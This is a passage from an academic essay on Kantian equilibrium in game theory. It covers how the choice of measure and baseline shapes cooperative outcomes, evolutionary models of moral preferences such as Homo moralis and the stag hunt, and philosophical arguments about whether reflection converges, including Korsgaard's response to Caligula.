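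The theorem puts no limit on how badly somebody may do. In the unequal garden, it is efficient for Anna and Ben to contribute 5 each, which leaves Ben with 7.22 and Anna with −15, down from the 4.75 she got when they both played Nash. This is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if Anna's first 4.5 units and Ben's first 0.5 don't count. Anna could call these minimums outrageous, and most people would agree, but she couldn't use the multiplicative test to show it.

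Sloev and Lianos see an advantage in this freedom. A society can decide which efficient outcome it considers just, set minimum standards to match, and leave the rest to Kantian reasoning. They also suggest that countries or industries may cooperate to different degrees because they inherited different baselines, not because some are more moral than others. That is possible, but if every efficient pattern of this kind is Kantian under some baseline, a community's efficient cooperation doesn't show that its members universalize unless we know their baseline independently.

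### Tonnes or money

Even if everyone agrees to count from zero, they still have to choose what to count. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) illustrates this with two countries that can cut their emissions. Each country's payoff is the total cut by both, minus its own spending. To cut its emissions by q, a country must spend k(e^q − 1), so each additional unit costs more than the last. The constant k is 0.2 for country 1 and 0.5 for country 2, so cuts are cheaper for country 1.

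Each country could ask whether it would like both countries to change their emission cuts by the same percentage, or it could ask the same question about their spending. Either would be a natural reading of "everyone does their part".

| How they choose | Country 1 cuts | Country 2 cuts | Country 1 spends | Country 2 spends | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
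| Nash | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Kantian, rescaling cuts | 2.15 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Kantian, rescaling spending | 2.23 | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Total cuts are almost the same in the two Kantian outcomes, about 3.71 and 3.70, and both countries do better than under Nash play. But the countries share the gains differently. If they rescale cuts, Country 1 gains 0.69 over the Nash outcome and Country 2 gains only 0.03. If they rescale spending, Country 1 gains 0.53 and Country 2 gains 0.23. In each case, neither country is cheating and both use the same measure.

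The paper also shows how the equilibrium condition depends on the way we measure actions. At a multiplicative equilibrium, if we multiply the effect of each person's action on any one player's payoff by the size of that action, the products add up to zero. If we instead measure person j's action qj by an increasing function fj(qj), such as its cost, the weight on the effect of j's action changes from qj to fj(qj)/fj′(qj), where fj′ is the slope of fj. The new weight is proportional to how far j's action moves when everyone's measured contribution rises by 1%. For the two countries, raising both budgets by 1% raises their cuts by different percentages, so the condition changes.

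Some changes of measure don't affect the equilibrium. In both gardens, a person's burden is proportional to the square of their work, so doubling everyone's work quadruples everyone's burden. Anna and Ben therefore get the same equilibrium whether they count work or burden. The same is true of any change of measure that raises everyone's action to the same power, even if it also multiplies each person's action by a different constant.

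Relabelling actions is also harmless when the players are alike, all contribute the same positive amount, and have their actions relabelled in the same way. This is why two equally strong Kantians could still reach 1 each when they counted from 0.5. Sloev and Lianos point out that symmetric examples can therefore hide the problem, and much of the theory's appeal comes from such examples.

Roemer's choice between multiplying and adding is a choice of how to measure contributions. Adding the same amount to everyone's x multiplies everyone's e^x by the same factor, so the additive test is the multiplicative test with contributions measured by e^x. Hardly anyone measures gardening that way, but many people think in terms of "another hour each", which is an additive change.

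### Choosing the measure for advantage

If the facts don't settle which scale to measure actions on, someone might pick the one that gives them the highest payoff. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Moral Geometry*, study a Kantian who publicly and irrevocably chooses a scale before playing against a Nasher. The scale must be the same for both players and assign larger numbers to larger actions. Her choice doesn't change anyone's payoffs or options.

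In their first example, two firms decide how much to produce, and each earns its own output times the difference between 10 and the total output. Two Nashers would each produce 3.33 and earn 11.11. A Kantian firm that counts output in the ordinary way would like the total to be 5, the monopoly output. But whenever it cuts its output, the Nasher raises its own by half as much, so the total stays above 5 until the Kantian produces nothing and the Nasher has the whole market.

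With the right scale, the Kantian can get as close as she likes to the Nash payoff of 11.11, although she can't reach it. To earn 10.94, for example, she produces 3.23 while her rival produces 3.38. This requires a scale on which a common 1% step changes her output by more than twenty times the percentage it changes his. Asking "What if we both did this?" is then almost the same as asking "What if I did this?", so she reasons almost exactly as a Nasher would.

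In the second example, two firms set prices for similar products, and when one raises its price, the other wants to charge more too. Two Nashers each charge 6.67 and earn 44.44. A Kantian who uses ordinary prices charges 8.57 and earns 42.86, while the Nasher undercuts her at 7.14 and earns 51.02. If she chooses the right scale, she charges 7.14, he charges 6.79, and she earns 44.64. This is the most she could earn by setting her price first and letting him respond, which economists call Stackelberg leadership.

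Her gain over the Nash outcome is less than half a percent. For both examples, the paper verifies only that the Kantian wouldn't want a small rescaling, not that she would reject every large one. But it does show that self-interest can enter through the choice of measure. The price-setting firm chose her scale to make more money. Once it is in place, she sincerely asks what she would like both firms to do, so checking whether she universalizes wouldn't reveal that motive. Sloev and Lianos mention carbon-intensity figures and corporate sustainability ratings as real cases in which organisations may have some say over the measure.

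Having to use a single common scale restrains her somewhat. If she could use one scale for her own price and a different one for her rival's, she could make her Kantian condition match the Stackelberg leader's at every response her rival might give. In the output example, even two scales wouldn't work, because one of them would have to assign smaller numbers to larger outputs.

### Whether one measure is morally privileged

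The philosophical objection came before these models. According to Sloev and Lianos, Sher (2020), in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, argued that people's preferences aren't enough to determine a Kantian equilibrium, and that the theory also needs a way of measuring actions that has some moral justification. If Sher is right, people have to agree on that moral basis before they can cooperate, which would undermine one of the main attractions of Roemer's theory, that people can cooperate while consulting only their own preferences.

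By the same account, Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, accepted that relabelling can change the equilibrium but didn't regard this as merely a defect. In his view, people who cooperate have to recognise what makes their positions alike, and they express this in how they describe actions, so the description is part of the moral content of the situation. This seems right for fishers with similar boats on one lake, who can all see that an hour of fishing is the same action for each of them. It is less helpful for the two countries, whose positions are alike in several ways that point to different outcomes.

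Using only natural units would rule out most contrived scales, including the one that rescued the firm in the output example, but it wouldn't always settle which scale to use. People choose hours of fishing, not squared hours or logarithms of hours. For cutting emissions, however, tonnes and money are both natural units. The natural zero is also uncertain, since a neighbour who clears only her own doorstep might count that as doing her part or as doing nothing for the street.

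Or people could settle the measure by convention. Sloev and Lianos, writing on the Pareto frontier, compare the choice of baseline to a social contract and suggest that people often find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on a final division. Once people have a convention, they can use Kantian reasoning to decide how much each should do. But the two countries can't find the convention by asking the Kantian question again. If each asks which measure it would like both to use, country 1 prefers emission cuts, which give it 2.19 instead of 2.03, and country 2 prefers spending, which gives it 2.03 instead of 1.83.

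Another approach is to compare what actions do for people rather than the actions themselves. Salonia treats two changes as the same if they involve an equal sacrifice of whatever the players are aiming at. Renaming the actions then makes no difference, and in symmetric games the method agrees with Roemer's. Grillo objects that Salonia calculates each player's sacrifice with the other's action held fixed, so people who act together may not sacrifice equally, and the outcome can be inefficient or leave someone worse off than under Nash play. Grillo's equal-gain rule avoids both faults, but its result depends on the units used to measure satisfaction. If we halved the size of Ben's units, which would double all his payoff numbers, "equal" gains in the unequal garden would give Anna about 1.06 and Ben 0.53 in the old units, instead of 0.70 each.

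### The same difficulty in Kant

Kant's own test has a well-known version of this problem, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised in 1958. The result depends on how a person words the maxim. "I will make a promise I don't intend to keep whenever I need money" fails, because if everyone acted on it nobody would believe such promises. "I will make a promise I don't intend to keep whenever I need exactly £137 to repair a blue bicycle" seems to pass, because so few people would be in that position that others would still believe promises. The wording can also make an innocent action fail. "I will shop at four o'clock, because the market is empty then" defeats itself if everyone adopts it, but "I will shop when the market is quiet" doesn't.

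Kantians usually reply that a maxim is the rule the person is really acting on, not just any sentence that fits what they did. If the borrower would also have lied for £138, or to repair a red bicycle, then the exact amount and the colour aren't part of the maxim, and the test applies to the version without them. This reply works well for the blue bicycle, but it is less useful when someone acts on a rule that really is narrow, or when they couldn't say how far their rule extends.

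A defender of Roemer's theory could give the same reply and say that the right measure is the one people actually think in. The measure would then be a psychological fact, which researchers could investigate by asking people. But Anna and Ben might think in different measures. Suppose that in the unequal garden Anna counts all her work, while Ben regards his first 8 units as owed anyway and counts only the rest. The only outcome with positive counted work that neither would want to rescale, each using their own measure, has Anna contributing about 2.50 and Ben 10.04. Anna gets 6.27 and Ben gets 1.35. They would both be better off if they both worked less. For example, if they contributed 1.4 and 7, they would get 6.44 and 2.96. The efficiency theorem doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that everyone considers the same set of common changes.

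Kant's ethics is only a limited guide to Kantian equilibria. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* notes that these equilibria can also be read as a form of rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general adoption would have the best results. Kant's test only sorts maxims into those one may act on and those one may not, so modest changes of wording often don't change the verdict. But Roemer's players look for the best common change, and a modest change in the scale on which actions are measured can change their answer.

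For values, the wording problem is closer to Kant's version than to Roemer's, because values aren't measured in units such as tonnes or hours. The monk's action could be described as "enter a monastery", which fails the test, or "follow your vocation", which passes. One could ask him the Kantians' question, whether he would have answered a call to medicine just as readily. If he would, "follow your vocation" is a fair description of what he values. If he says that only prayer would do, it isn't, and the test may reject something he has given his life to.

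### One target or many

When people are alike and count their actions the same way, changing the measure usually leaves their cooperative outcome unchanged, and it makes sense to speak of a single target, apart from traps like the one at 0.5. When people differ, each description has its own target, and varying the minimums alone can produce every efficient outcome in which everyone contributes. So each situation has definite Kantian equilibria only if the situation includes a shared description of what people are doing.

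A theory of drift would therefore need to explain how people come to share a description of the action, as well as how they then act. They might bargain over it, inherit it, or have it imposed on them, and none of these requires asking what everyone should do. A rule that excluded the first 4.5 units of Anna's work could last for generations because it suited Ben, even if both of them universalized sincerely the whole time.

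## Models of populations: whether interaction leads to Kantian conduct

Suppose people have somehow agreed on how to count contributions. Anna and Ben belong to a large population in which equally strong neighbours pair up to share gardens. Some people always contribute 1, the Kantian amount, and the rest always contribute 0.5, the Nash amount. From time to time people copy one another, more often copying those who are doing well. Does contributing 1 spread or die out?

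The usual tool for such questions is the replicator dynamics, a rule under which a kind of behaviour grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the population's average. Let p be the share of people who contribute 1, F1 their average payoff, and F0 the average payoff of those who contribute 0.5. The share then changes at the speed

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(F1 − F0).

The share p rises when contributing 1 gives a higher payoff and falls when it gives a lower one. The factor p(1 − p) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because there are few people to copy or few left to switch. Biologists use the same equation for behaviour that spreads through offspring instead of imitation.

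When people pair up at random and a share p of them contribute 1, those who contribute 1 average 0.5 + 0.5p and those who contribute 0.5 average 0.75 + 0.5p. Contributing 0.5 therefore yields 0.25 more whatever p is, so contributing 1 dies out even if 99% of people do it at the start. A population where everyone contributes 1 is a fixed point, but a single newcomer who contributes 0.5 starts the decline.

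### Meeting one's own kind

The result changes if people tend to meet others like themselves. Assortativity, written σ, measures this tendency, from 0 when people meet at random to 1 when they meet only their own type. If p is the share of people who contribute 1, someone who contributes 1 meets another such person with probability σ + (1 − σ)p, while someone who contributes 0.5 meets someone who contributes 1 with probability (1 − σ)p.

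Working out the averages again gives F1 − F0 = 0.5σ − 0.25, so people who contribute 1 spread only when σ is greater than one half. The table shows the payoffs when half the population contributes 1.

| σ | Average payoff from contributing 1 | Average payoff from contributing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

But people can contribute amounts other than 0.5 and 1. Suppose σ is 0.8 and everyone contributes 1, so everyone gets 1. A few newcomers who contribute 0.9 get 0.99 when they meet each other and 1.09 when they meet anyone else. They average 1.01, so they spread.

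To find out where this stops, we need the idea of evolutionary stability, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, any rare alternative earns less. In a population that contributes x, a rare newcomer who contributes y meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident. Her average payoff is

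(1 − σ)(x + y − y²) + σ(2y − y²) = (1 − σ)x + (1 + σ)y − y².

This is highest at y = (1 + σ)/2. If the residents already contribute that amount, any newcomer who contributes a different amount earns less than the residents do. The stable contribution in this garden therefore lies a fraction σ of the way from the Nash amount to the Kantian amount. It reaches the Kantian amount only if people never meet anyone unlike themselves.

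### Homo moralis

People usually adjust how much they garden to their aims and circumstances, rather than inheriting or copying a fixed amount. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, therefore let selection act on preferences. In their model, each person chooses what their own preferences favour, but the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Someone who loves gardening may be happy to contribute 3, but that won't help her preferences spread if it leaves her materially worse off.

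The preferences that do well belong to an agent they call Homo moralis, who gives weight 1 − κ to their own payoff and weight κ to the payoff they would get if others acted as they do. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the other person does y, Homo moralis chooses x to maximize

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

With κ = 0 this is plain self-interest, and with κ = 1 it is the pure Kantian question. In the garden, Homo moralis contributes (1 + κ)/2.

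This is the newcomer's average payoff with κ in place of σ, which explains most of the theorem. Homo moralis residents with κ equal to σ already do what would earn a rare newcomer the most, so a newcomer who behaves differently earns less than they do. If the residents' preferences lead them to do anything else, some other action would earn a newcomer more. Because the model allows every continuous preference, some possible newcomers like that action best and always take it, and they earn more than the residents.

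Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, prove this for groups of any size. Homo moralis with the matching weight is stable against every type that would behave differently, and any resident type that behaves differently from it is unstable. Pure selfishness is unstable whenever there is some assortativity and people's payoffs depend on one another. If ten people share a garden and σ is 0.1, the stable contribution is 0.95, which is again a fraction σ of the way from the Nashers' contribution of 0.5 to the Kantian equilibrium of 5.

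In the working paper behind the 2013 article, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate σ for several ways in which people might be matched. Each sibling in the table below has the same type as one parent, chosen at random, and the parents pair up without regard to type.

| Who shares the garden | σ | Stable contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 0.75 |
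| Business partners, if 80% of people team up with a former schoolmate and schools teach the values | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Influences from outside the family can lower σ. If each full sibling has only an 80% chance of taking after a parent, and otherwise takes after a random adult, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The theory also predicts that the same person will be more moral with relatives than in an anonymous market, because σ is higher among relatives. We should therefore not expect a whole society to drift toward a single degree of morality.

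The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The population is infinitely large, the interaction is symmetric, and only one new type appears at a time. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences, though people know how common each type is among those they are likely to meet. The matching process is set outside the model, so people can't look for better partners. Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, themselves call such environments "starkly simplified". DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticize this kind of model for assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their own preferences. This assumption is demanding because people may barely know what game they are in.

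Even within the model, selection acts only on what people do. If σ is 0.5, Homo moralis contributes 0.75, but someone else might contribute the same amount out of habit, and so would an altruist who cares half as much about her partner's payoff as about her own. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these types, because a rare newcomer of any of them earns as much as the residents. This is a problem for the idea that interaction filters out everything except genuine values, since a trader who deals fairly only to attract customers will survive selection as long as he deals fairly.

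### Stability and attraction

A theorem about resisting newcomers also doesn't show that a population will reach the stable state. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, point out that earlier work had not established convergence. Biologists call a state a "Garden of Eden" if no rare newcomer can invade it but gradual change never leads to it from anywhere else.

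In Anna and Ben's garden, the stable state is also an attractor. If σ is 0.5 and everyone contributes 0.6, newcomers who contribute slightly more do better, and if everyone contributes 0.9, newcomers who contribute slightly less do better. Small changes therefore move κ toward 0.5 and contributions toward 0.75. Alger and Lehmann find more generally that, when types are hidden, κ tends to evolve toward the relatedness of the people who interact, which is the biologists' counterpart of σ. This is the best evidence from these models for a drift toward Kantian conduct, but the drift usually stops short of fully Kantian conduct.

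In some games, a partial moral weight (κ below 1) is enough for full Kantian conduct. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 3, a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Alger and Weibull's results imply that Homo moralis never cooperates in this game if κ is 0.25 or less, cooperates more often as κ rises above that, and always cooperates once κ reaches two thirds. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) concludes more broadly that sufficiently assortative matching selects cooperation in symmetric social dilemmas.

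 In the garden, where people can always contribute slightly less, no σ below 1 is sufficient for the full Kantian amount.

### The stag hunt

The garden has only one stable contribution for each value of σ. Many norms are different, because once people follow them they have no reason to stop. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

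The simple Kantian equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt stag, because each would rather have 4 than 3. This is also a Nash equilibrium, so unlike Anna in the garden, neither hunter has to resist a temptation. If interaction leads to Kantian conduct in any game, it should do so in this one.

Let p be the share of the population that hunts stag, and suppose that hunters meet at random. Hunting stag has an average payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if p is above three quarters. A population with 80% stag hunters moves toward everyone hunting stag, but one with 70% moves toward everyone hunting hare. Both end points are attractors, but the Kantian one, where everyone hunts stag, has the smaller basin of attraction.

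Moral motivation enlarges that basin. Homo moralis with weight κ values hunting stag at (1 − κ)4p + 4κ and hunting hare at 3. With κ = 0.5, these values are 2p + 2 and 3, so hunting stag is better once more than half the population does it.

| κ | Share of stag hunters needed for stag to be the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 0.75 or more | Practically none |

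Assortativity has the same effect even if hunters have no moral motivation. If σ is 0.5, people who always hunt stag meet each other often enough that stag hunting spreads whenever more than half the population does it.

Even so, a population can have the preferences that Alger and Weibull's theorem identifies and still be stuck hunting hare. If σ and κ are both 0.5 and everyone hunts hare, a few newcomers who hunt stag meet each other half the time and earn 2 on average, less than the 3 from hunting hare. The theorem shows which preferences can last, but people with those preferences may follow either norm, depending on their history.

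The stag hunt also distinguishes Homo moralis from the altruist, who behaved the same way in the garden example. When everyone else hunts hare, an altruist does too, however much she cares about her partner, because by hunting the stag alone she would lose 3 and her partner would gain nothing. A pure Kantian hunts the stag anyway and gets no food.

Real hunters also make mistakes and try things out. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young and, in a separate article, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied what happens when such mistakes and experiments keep occurring. In a simple version of their models, ten hunters each do what would have worked best given last season's behaviour, except that each has a 1% chance of doing the opposite. Three simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group from all hunting stag to hunting hare, which happens about once in 9,000 seasons, but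 moving from all hunting hare to stag takes eight, which happens about once in 200 trillion seasons. Over a long enough time, the group nearly always hunts hare.

Shocks therefore favour the safer norm over the better one when the two conflict. With κ at 0.5, they favour neither, and above that they favour stag. However, these long-run results may have little to do with actual history. In a group of a hundred with the same error rate, it takes 26 simultaneous mistakes to move the group away from stag, which is too unlikely to expect within a lifetime, so the norm a large group starts with matters more than the one shocks would eventually lead it to.

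### Kantians among Nashers

Alger and Weibull's Homo moralis has partly moral preferences, but he takes what others do as given and looks for his best reply, so he is not a Kantian optimizer in Roemer's sense. In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* (2012), Curry and Roemer instead hold preferences fixed and let selection act on how people optimize. They find that Kantians outcompete Nashers if players can tell whom they are facing, and that selection favours Nashers otherwise.

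Roemer devotes a chapter of *How We Cooperate* to whether Kantians can resist invasion by Nashers. He claims that in games of pure coordination, where people gain only by matching one another, Kantians drive Nashers to extinction. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, models the dynamics explicitly and finds that Kantians don't always do so.

In the game of saying "high" or "low", whether Kantians do better than Nashers can depend on which equilibrium the Nashers play. Suppose each player gets 2 if both say "high", 1 if both say "low", and nothing if their answers differ. Kantians always say "high". In one of the game's several Nash equilibria, both players say "high" a third of the time. Nashers who do this average two thirds against anybody, and Kantians do better as long as they sometimes meet each other. But if Nashers always say "low", Kantians lose ground unless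 they make up more than a third of the population.

Nashers could also adapt. Once more than a third of the people they meet say "high", a sensible Nasher says "high" too. From then on Nashers and Kantians earn the same, so neither replaces the other. Everyone ends up acting as a Kantian would, although the Nashers have never asked the Kantian question.

In the garden example, a Kantian who counts contributions from zero does worse than a Nasher whichever type they meet. With a Kantian partner, a Kantian gets 1 and a Nasher gets 1.06. With a Nasher partner, a Kantian gets 0.65 and a Nasher gets 0.75. Kantians therefore disappear if people meet at random.

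Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that the result reverses if Kantians use the Nash amount as their reference point instead. If k is the share of Kantians in the population, their average payoff is then 0.75 + 0.25k, while Nashers get 0.75, so Kantians spread from any share above zero. They spread slowly at first, because their advantage is only 0.0025 when they are 1% of the population.

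This is one of the few models in which the full Kantian equilibrium attracts a population that meets at random. It also assumes that types are visible, so a Kantian knows whether to contribute 1 or 0.5, and that two Kantians never get stuck at 0.5 each. Sloev and Lianos do not explain how people would come to count from the Nash amount.

### Visible types and chosen partners

If meetings are random and types are hidden, selection leads to self-interest. Earlier models reached this conclusion, and Alger and Weibull's theorem includes it as the case σ = 0. When types are visible, people respond to what they know about their partners, so selection usually favours something other than self-interest, though not necessarily anything Kantian.

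The two pairs of firms that illustrated the choice of scale show how the direction can vary. The price-setting firm gained slightly by charging more than the Nash price, because its rival then charged more too. So a visible inclination toward higher prices, which both firms prefer, can spread.

When the firms choose output, visibility rewards a firm for producing more rather than holding back. Two selfish firms each produce 3.33 and earn 11.11. If one firm visibly holds back and produces 3, its rival raises output to 3.5 and the first firm earns only 10.5. If a firm has a reputation for always producing 4, its rival cuts back to 3 and the firm with the reputation earns 12.

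Alger and Lehmann also find that the result depends on the details. If people can see each other's types but can't vary their own moral weight in response, that weight evolves to a value that depends on the interaction and on how the population lives and reproduces. If they can vary it, they become pure Kantians toward their own type. They use toward other types whatever weight would be stable if types were visible and the population mixed freely. In the garden, they contribute 1 with their own type and 0.5 with others. Once everyone belongs to the same type, everyone contributes 1, even if people meet at random.

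That outcome depends on how reliably people can recognize each other's types. Someone who passes for a Kantian and contributes 0.5 gets 1.25 each time she meets a real Kantian. If such impostors can appear, types are hidden again, and contributing 1 becomes less common unless something else keeps the types apart.

Assortativity may result from people's own choice of partners, as it does in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023). Two people who would do better together can leave their current partners and pair up. Each person has a visible label that may reveal only part of their type, and in every stable outcome people pair only with others who have the same label. Partners also achieve an efficient outcome if their label may include "parochial efficient" agents, who care about doing well jointly with their own kind. Selfish people who accept moral constraints can be at a disadvantage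 in many games.

This gives the drift claim some support, because it offers a reason why assortativity might be high without anyone arranging it, and why partners might then reach the outcome they would both choose. But the preferences that succeed are attached to a group. Loyalty to people who carry the right label is close to what the claim calls an ideological consideration, which interaction is supposed to remove.

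### Choosing to universalize

In the models so far, a person either universalizes or doesn't. *Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2020) makes the decision to universalize part of the game. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player who universalizes gets a "psychic" payoff equal to that of mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. She is satisfied because she has done what she would want both to do. If both players universalize, they are also materially better off than in the Nash equilibrium.

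We can apply this assumption to the garden, again with a choice between contributing 1 and 0.5. If Anna universalizes, she contributes 1 and feels as though she had received 1. If she doesn't, she contributes 0.5 and gets 0.75 or 1.25, depending on Ben. Universalizing is more satisfying as long as she thinks Ben is less than 50% likely to contribute 1. If people in a large population switch to whichever approach satisfies them more, half of them end up universalizing, because taking advantage of the others is more attractive when more than half universalize and a clear conscience is more attractive when fewer than half do.

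When half the population contributes 1, universalizers get an average material payoff of 0.75 and the rest get 1. Universalizing therefore declines if people imitate the materially successful, or if material success determines who has children. So whether this process has a partly Kantian attractor depends on whether people revise their conduct according to how they feel about it or according to its material payoff.

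In *Kantian Dynamics*, Arioli (2025) models a population whose behaviour changes partly because some strategies earn more, as in the replicator dynamics, and partly because of a moral inclination toward cooperation. Lacombe (2023), in *Kantian evolutionary game theory*, a thesis that Arioli supervised, simulates an equation that combines these two influences for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and other standard games.

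In the garden, a simple rule in the same spirit would have self-interest and moral inclination both affect the share of people who contribute 1. Self-interest lowers the share, because a person always gets 0.25 less by contributing 1 than by contributing 0.5. Moral inclination raises it, because everyone would gain 0.25 if they all went from contributing 0.5 to contributing 1. Since the loss and the gain are equal, contributing 1 spreads if moral inclination has more than half the weight.

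A model that assumes a moral motive from the start can show how strong the motive has to be to change the outcome, but it can't be evidence that interaction produces the motive. Alger and Weibull's theorem is more informative on this point because it allows nearly any preference and derives the moral weight from the matching process.

### Selection among norms

A norm can spread without any change in people's preferences. Suppose Anna's village imposes a penalty worth 0.3 on anyone who contributes less than 1. Cutting her contribution to 0.5 would then save her 0.25 but incur the 0.3 penalty, so even a Nasher contributes 1. The village has reached the Kantian equilibrium, even though its members may all have κ = 0. Another village could use the same penalty to discourage anyone from contributing more than 0.5, perhaps because hard workers make the others look bad.

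Individual incentives keep both norms in place, so something else must favour one over the other. People in the first village get 1 each and people in the second get 0.75. If poorer villages imitate richer ones, or if richer villages grow faster, the first norm spreads. Roemer had this kind of group selection in mind when he suggested that Kantian conduct might be common. It works only if groups keep their norms distinct long enough for differences in wealth to matter, and if people keep bearing the burden of enforcing them. Alger and Weibull stress that their theorem works differently. Their Homo moralis survives because he leaves newcomers no better option, and his conduct usually doesn't make the group as rich as it could be.

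Competition between groups also rewards whatever benefits a group's members, even at outsiders' expense. Suppose many towns each have two firms that choose how much to produce. If firms imitate the most profitable pairs, they will learn to form cartels, which are Kantian equilibria among the firms alone.

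## Philosophical arguments about reflection: whether it leads everyone to the same place

In the population models, people changed their conduct because acting differently made them better off. People also change because they think about what they are doing and stop approving of it. For this kind of reflection to lead to Kantian equilibria, it must eventually stop changing what people approve of, different people must end up approving of the same conduct, and that conduct must be Kantian.

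None of these follows from the others. Suppose Anna's conscience tells her that people needn't give anything to charity, while Ben's tells him that they should give 12% of their income. They discuss it every month, and each then moves to the midpoint between the figure their own conscience supports and the figure the other last gave. Whatever figures they start with, Anna ends up at 4% and Ben at 8%, so they still disagree even though the process has exactly one fixed point and always leads to it.

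Now suppose they forget their original convictions, and each moves halfway toward the other's latest figure. If they start at 0% and 12%, they meet at 6%, but if they start at 10% and 20%, they meet at 15%. They always end up agreeing, but the figure depends on where they started, and it need not be the one they would most like everyone to give. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) treats the same questions separately in a more general model of agents who adjust their beliefs to one another. In one version, a fixed point always exists, and there is only one if the agents don't respond to each other too strongly, but the agents usually hold different beliefs when they reach it.

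Reflection might also never settle. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading on which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Monday he happily books an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. If this happens every week, his values cycle. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) models a person who can choose the outlook from which she evaluates her actions, and finds that under some conditions no stationary equilibrium in definite choices exists.

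### A consistent monster

Philosophers often test theories of reflection on an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard described and Sharon Street later took up. This Caligula wants above all for other people to suffer. By stipulation, he makes no mistakes of fact or logic, none of his other values conflicts with this one, and he still wants it however long he thinks about it, so he is at a fixed point of reflection.

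Asking the Kantian question needn't change his mind. Suppose he meets his double, and each gains 1 for every unit of suffering the other undergoes and loses c for every unit he undergoes himself. If each inflicts x on the other, each ends up with x − cx. When c is greater than 1, both do best if x is zero, so the simple Kantian equilibrium is peace. But if c is less than 1, both gain more as x grows, and the equilibrium is for them to torture each other as much as they can. R. M. Hare, a philosopher who thought that moral judgments must apply to everyone alike, used the word "fanatics" for people like this second pair, who accept their rule even when they are its victims.

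Anyone who thinks reflection leads to something recognisably moral therefore needs a premise that deals with this Caligula.

### Korsgaard on what agents are committed to

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described moral reasoning as pointing toward a realm of ends, a community of rational beings who all make its laws and are all bound by them. Each member has their own ends, but these fit together in a system, and nobody treats anyone else merely as a means. Kant argued that we must act as though we were making laws for such a community. He thought it would come about if everyone did so, but that no one can count on the others. He therefore offered the realm of ends as a standard for conduct and didn't predict that people would drift toward it.

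Caligula doesn't meet that standard, since his victims can't share his goal of torturing them. But he might ask why he should care about meeting it. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) tries to show that he is already committed to the standard simply because he acts for reasons.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs a reason, and a reason requires a principle. Because the will is free, nothing outside it dictates which principle to adopt. The principle only has to be a law. People find their principles in what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "doctor". They can give up any one of these, but if they gave up all of them they would have no reasons to do anything.

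We need some identity or other because we are reflective creatures, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature our humanity. Anyone who values anything must therefore value humanity in themselves. Korsgaard extends this to other people because she thinks reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat their own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's.

The early steps of Korsgaard's argument rule out very little, because "cause as much suffering as possible" is also a law. Korsgaard herself distinguishes the requirement to act on some law from the moral law, which must be a law that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Caligula can accept that he must value his own capacity for reflection but deny that this gives him any reason to value his victims' capacity for it.

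Korsgaard replies that when somebody shouts at Caligula to stop, he can't hear it as mere noise. He understands the words, so he has already let the other person's reasons into his thinking. But Caligula knows that his victim has an excellent reason to want him to stop, and he enjoys that. Recognising that another person has a reason is different from having that reason oneself, and this step of the argument needs to show how the first leads to the second.

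Walden (2011), in *One and the Same Reason*, objects to treating reflection as only a check of a person's attitudes against a limited set of their other attitudes. Such reflection ends once the attitudes agree, and different people can complete it with different values. Walden thinks reason requires us to examine our judgments from ever more perspectives, and that a disagreement between perspectives always gives us some reason to reconsider. Caligula would then have to take his victims' view of him seriously, but they would also have to take his view of them seriously, and the requirement doesn't determine who should give way.

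### Parfit's mountain

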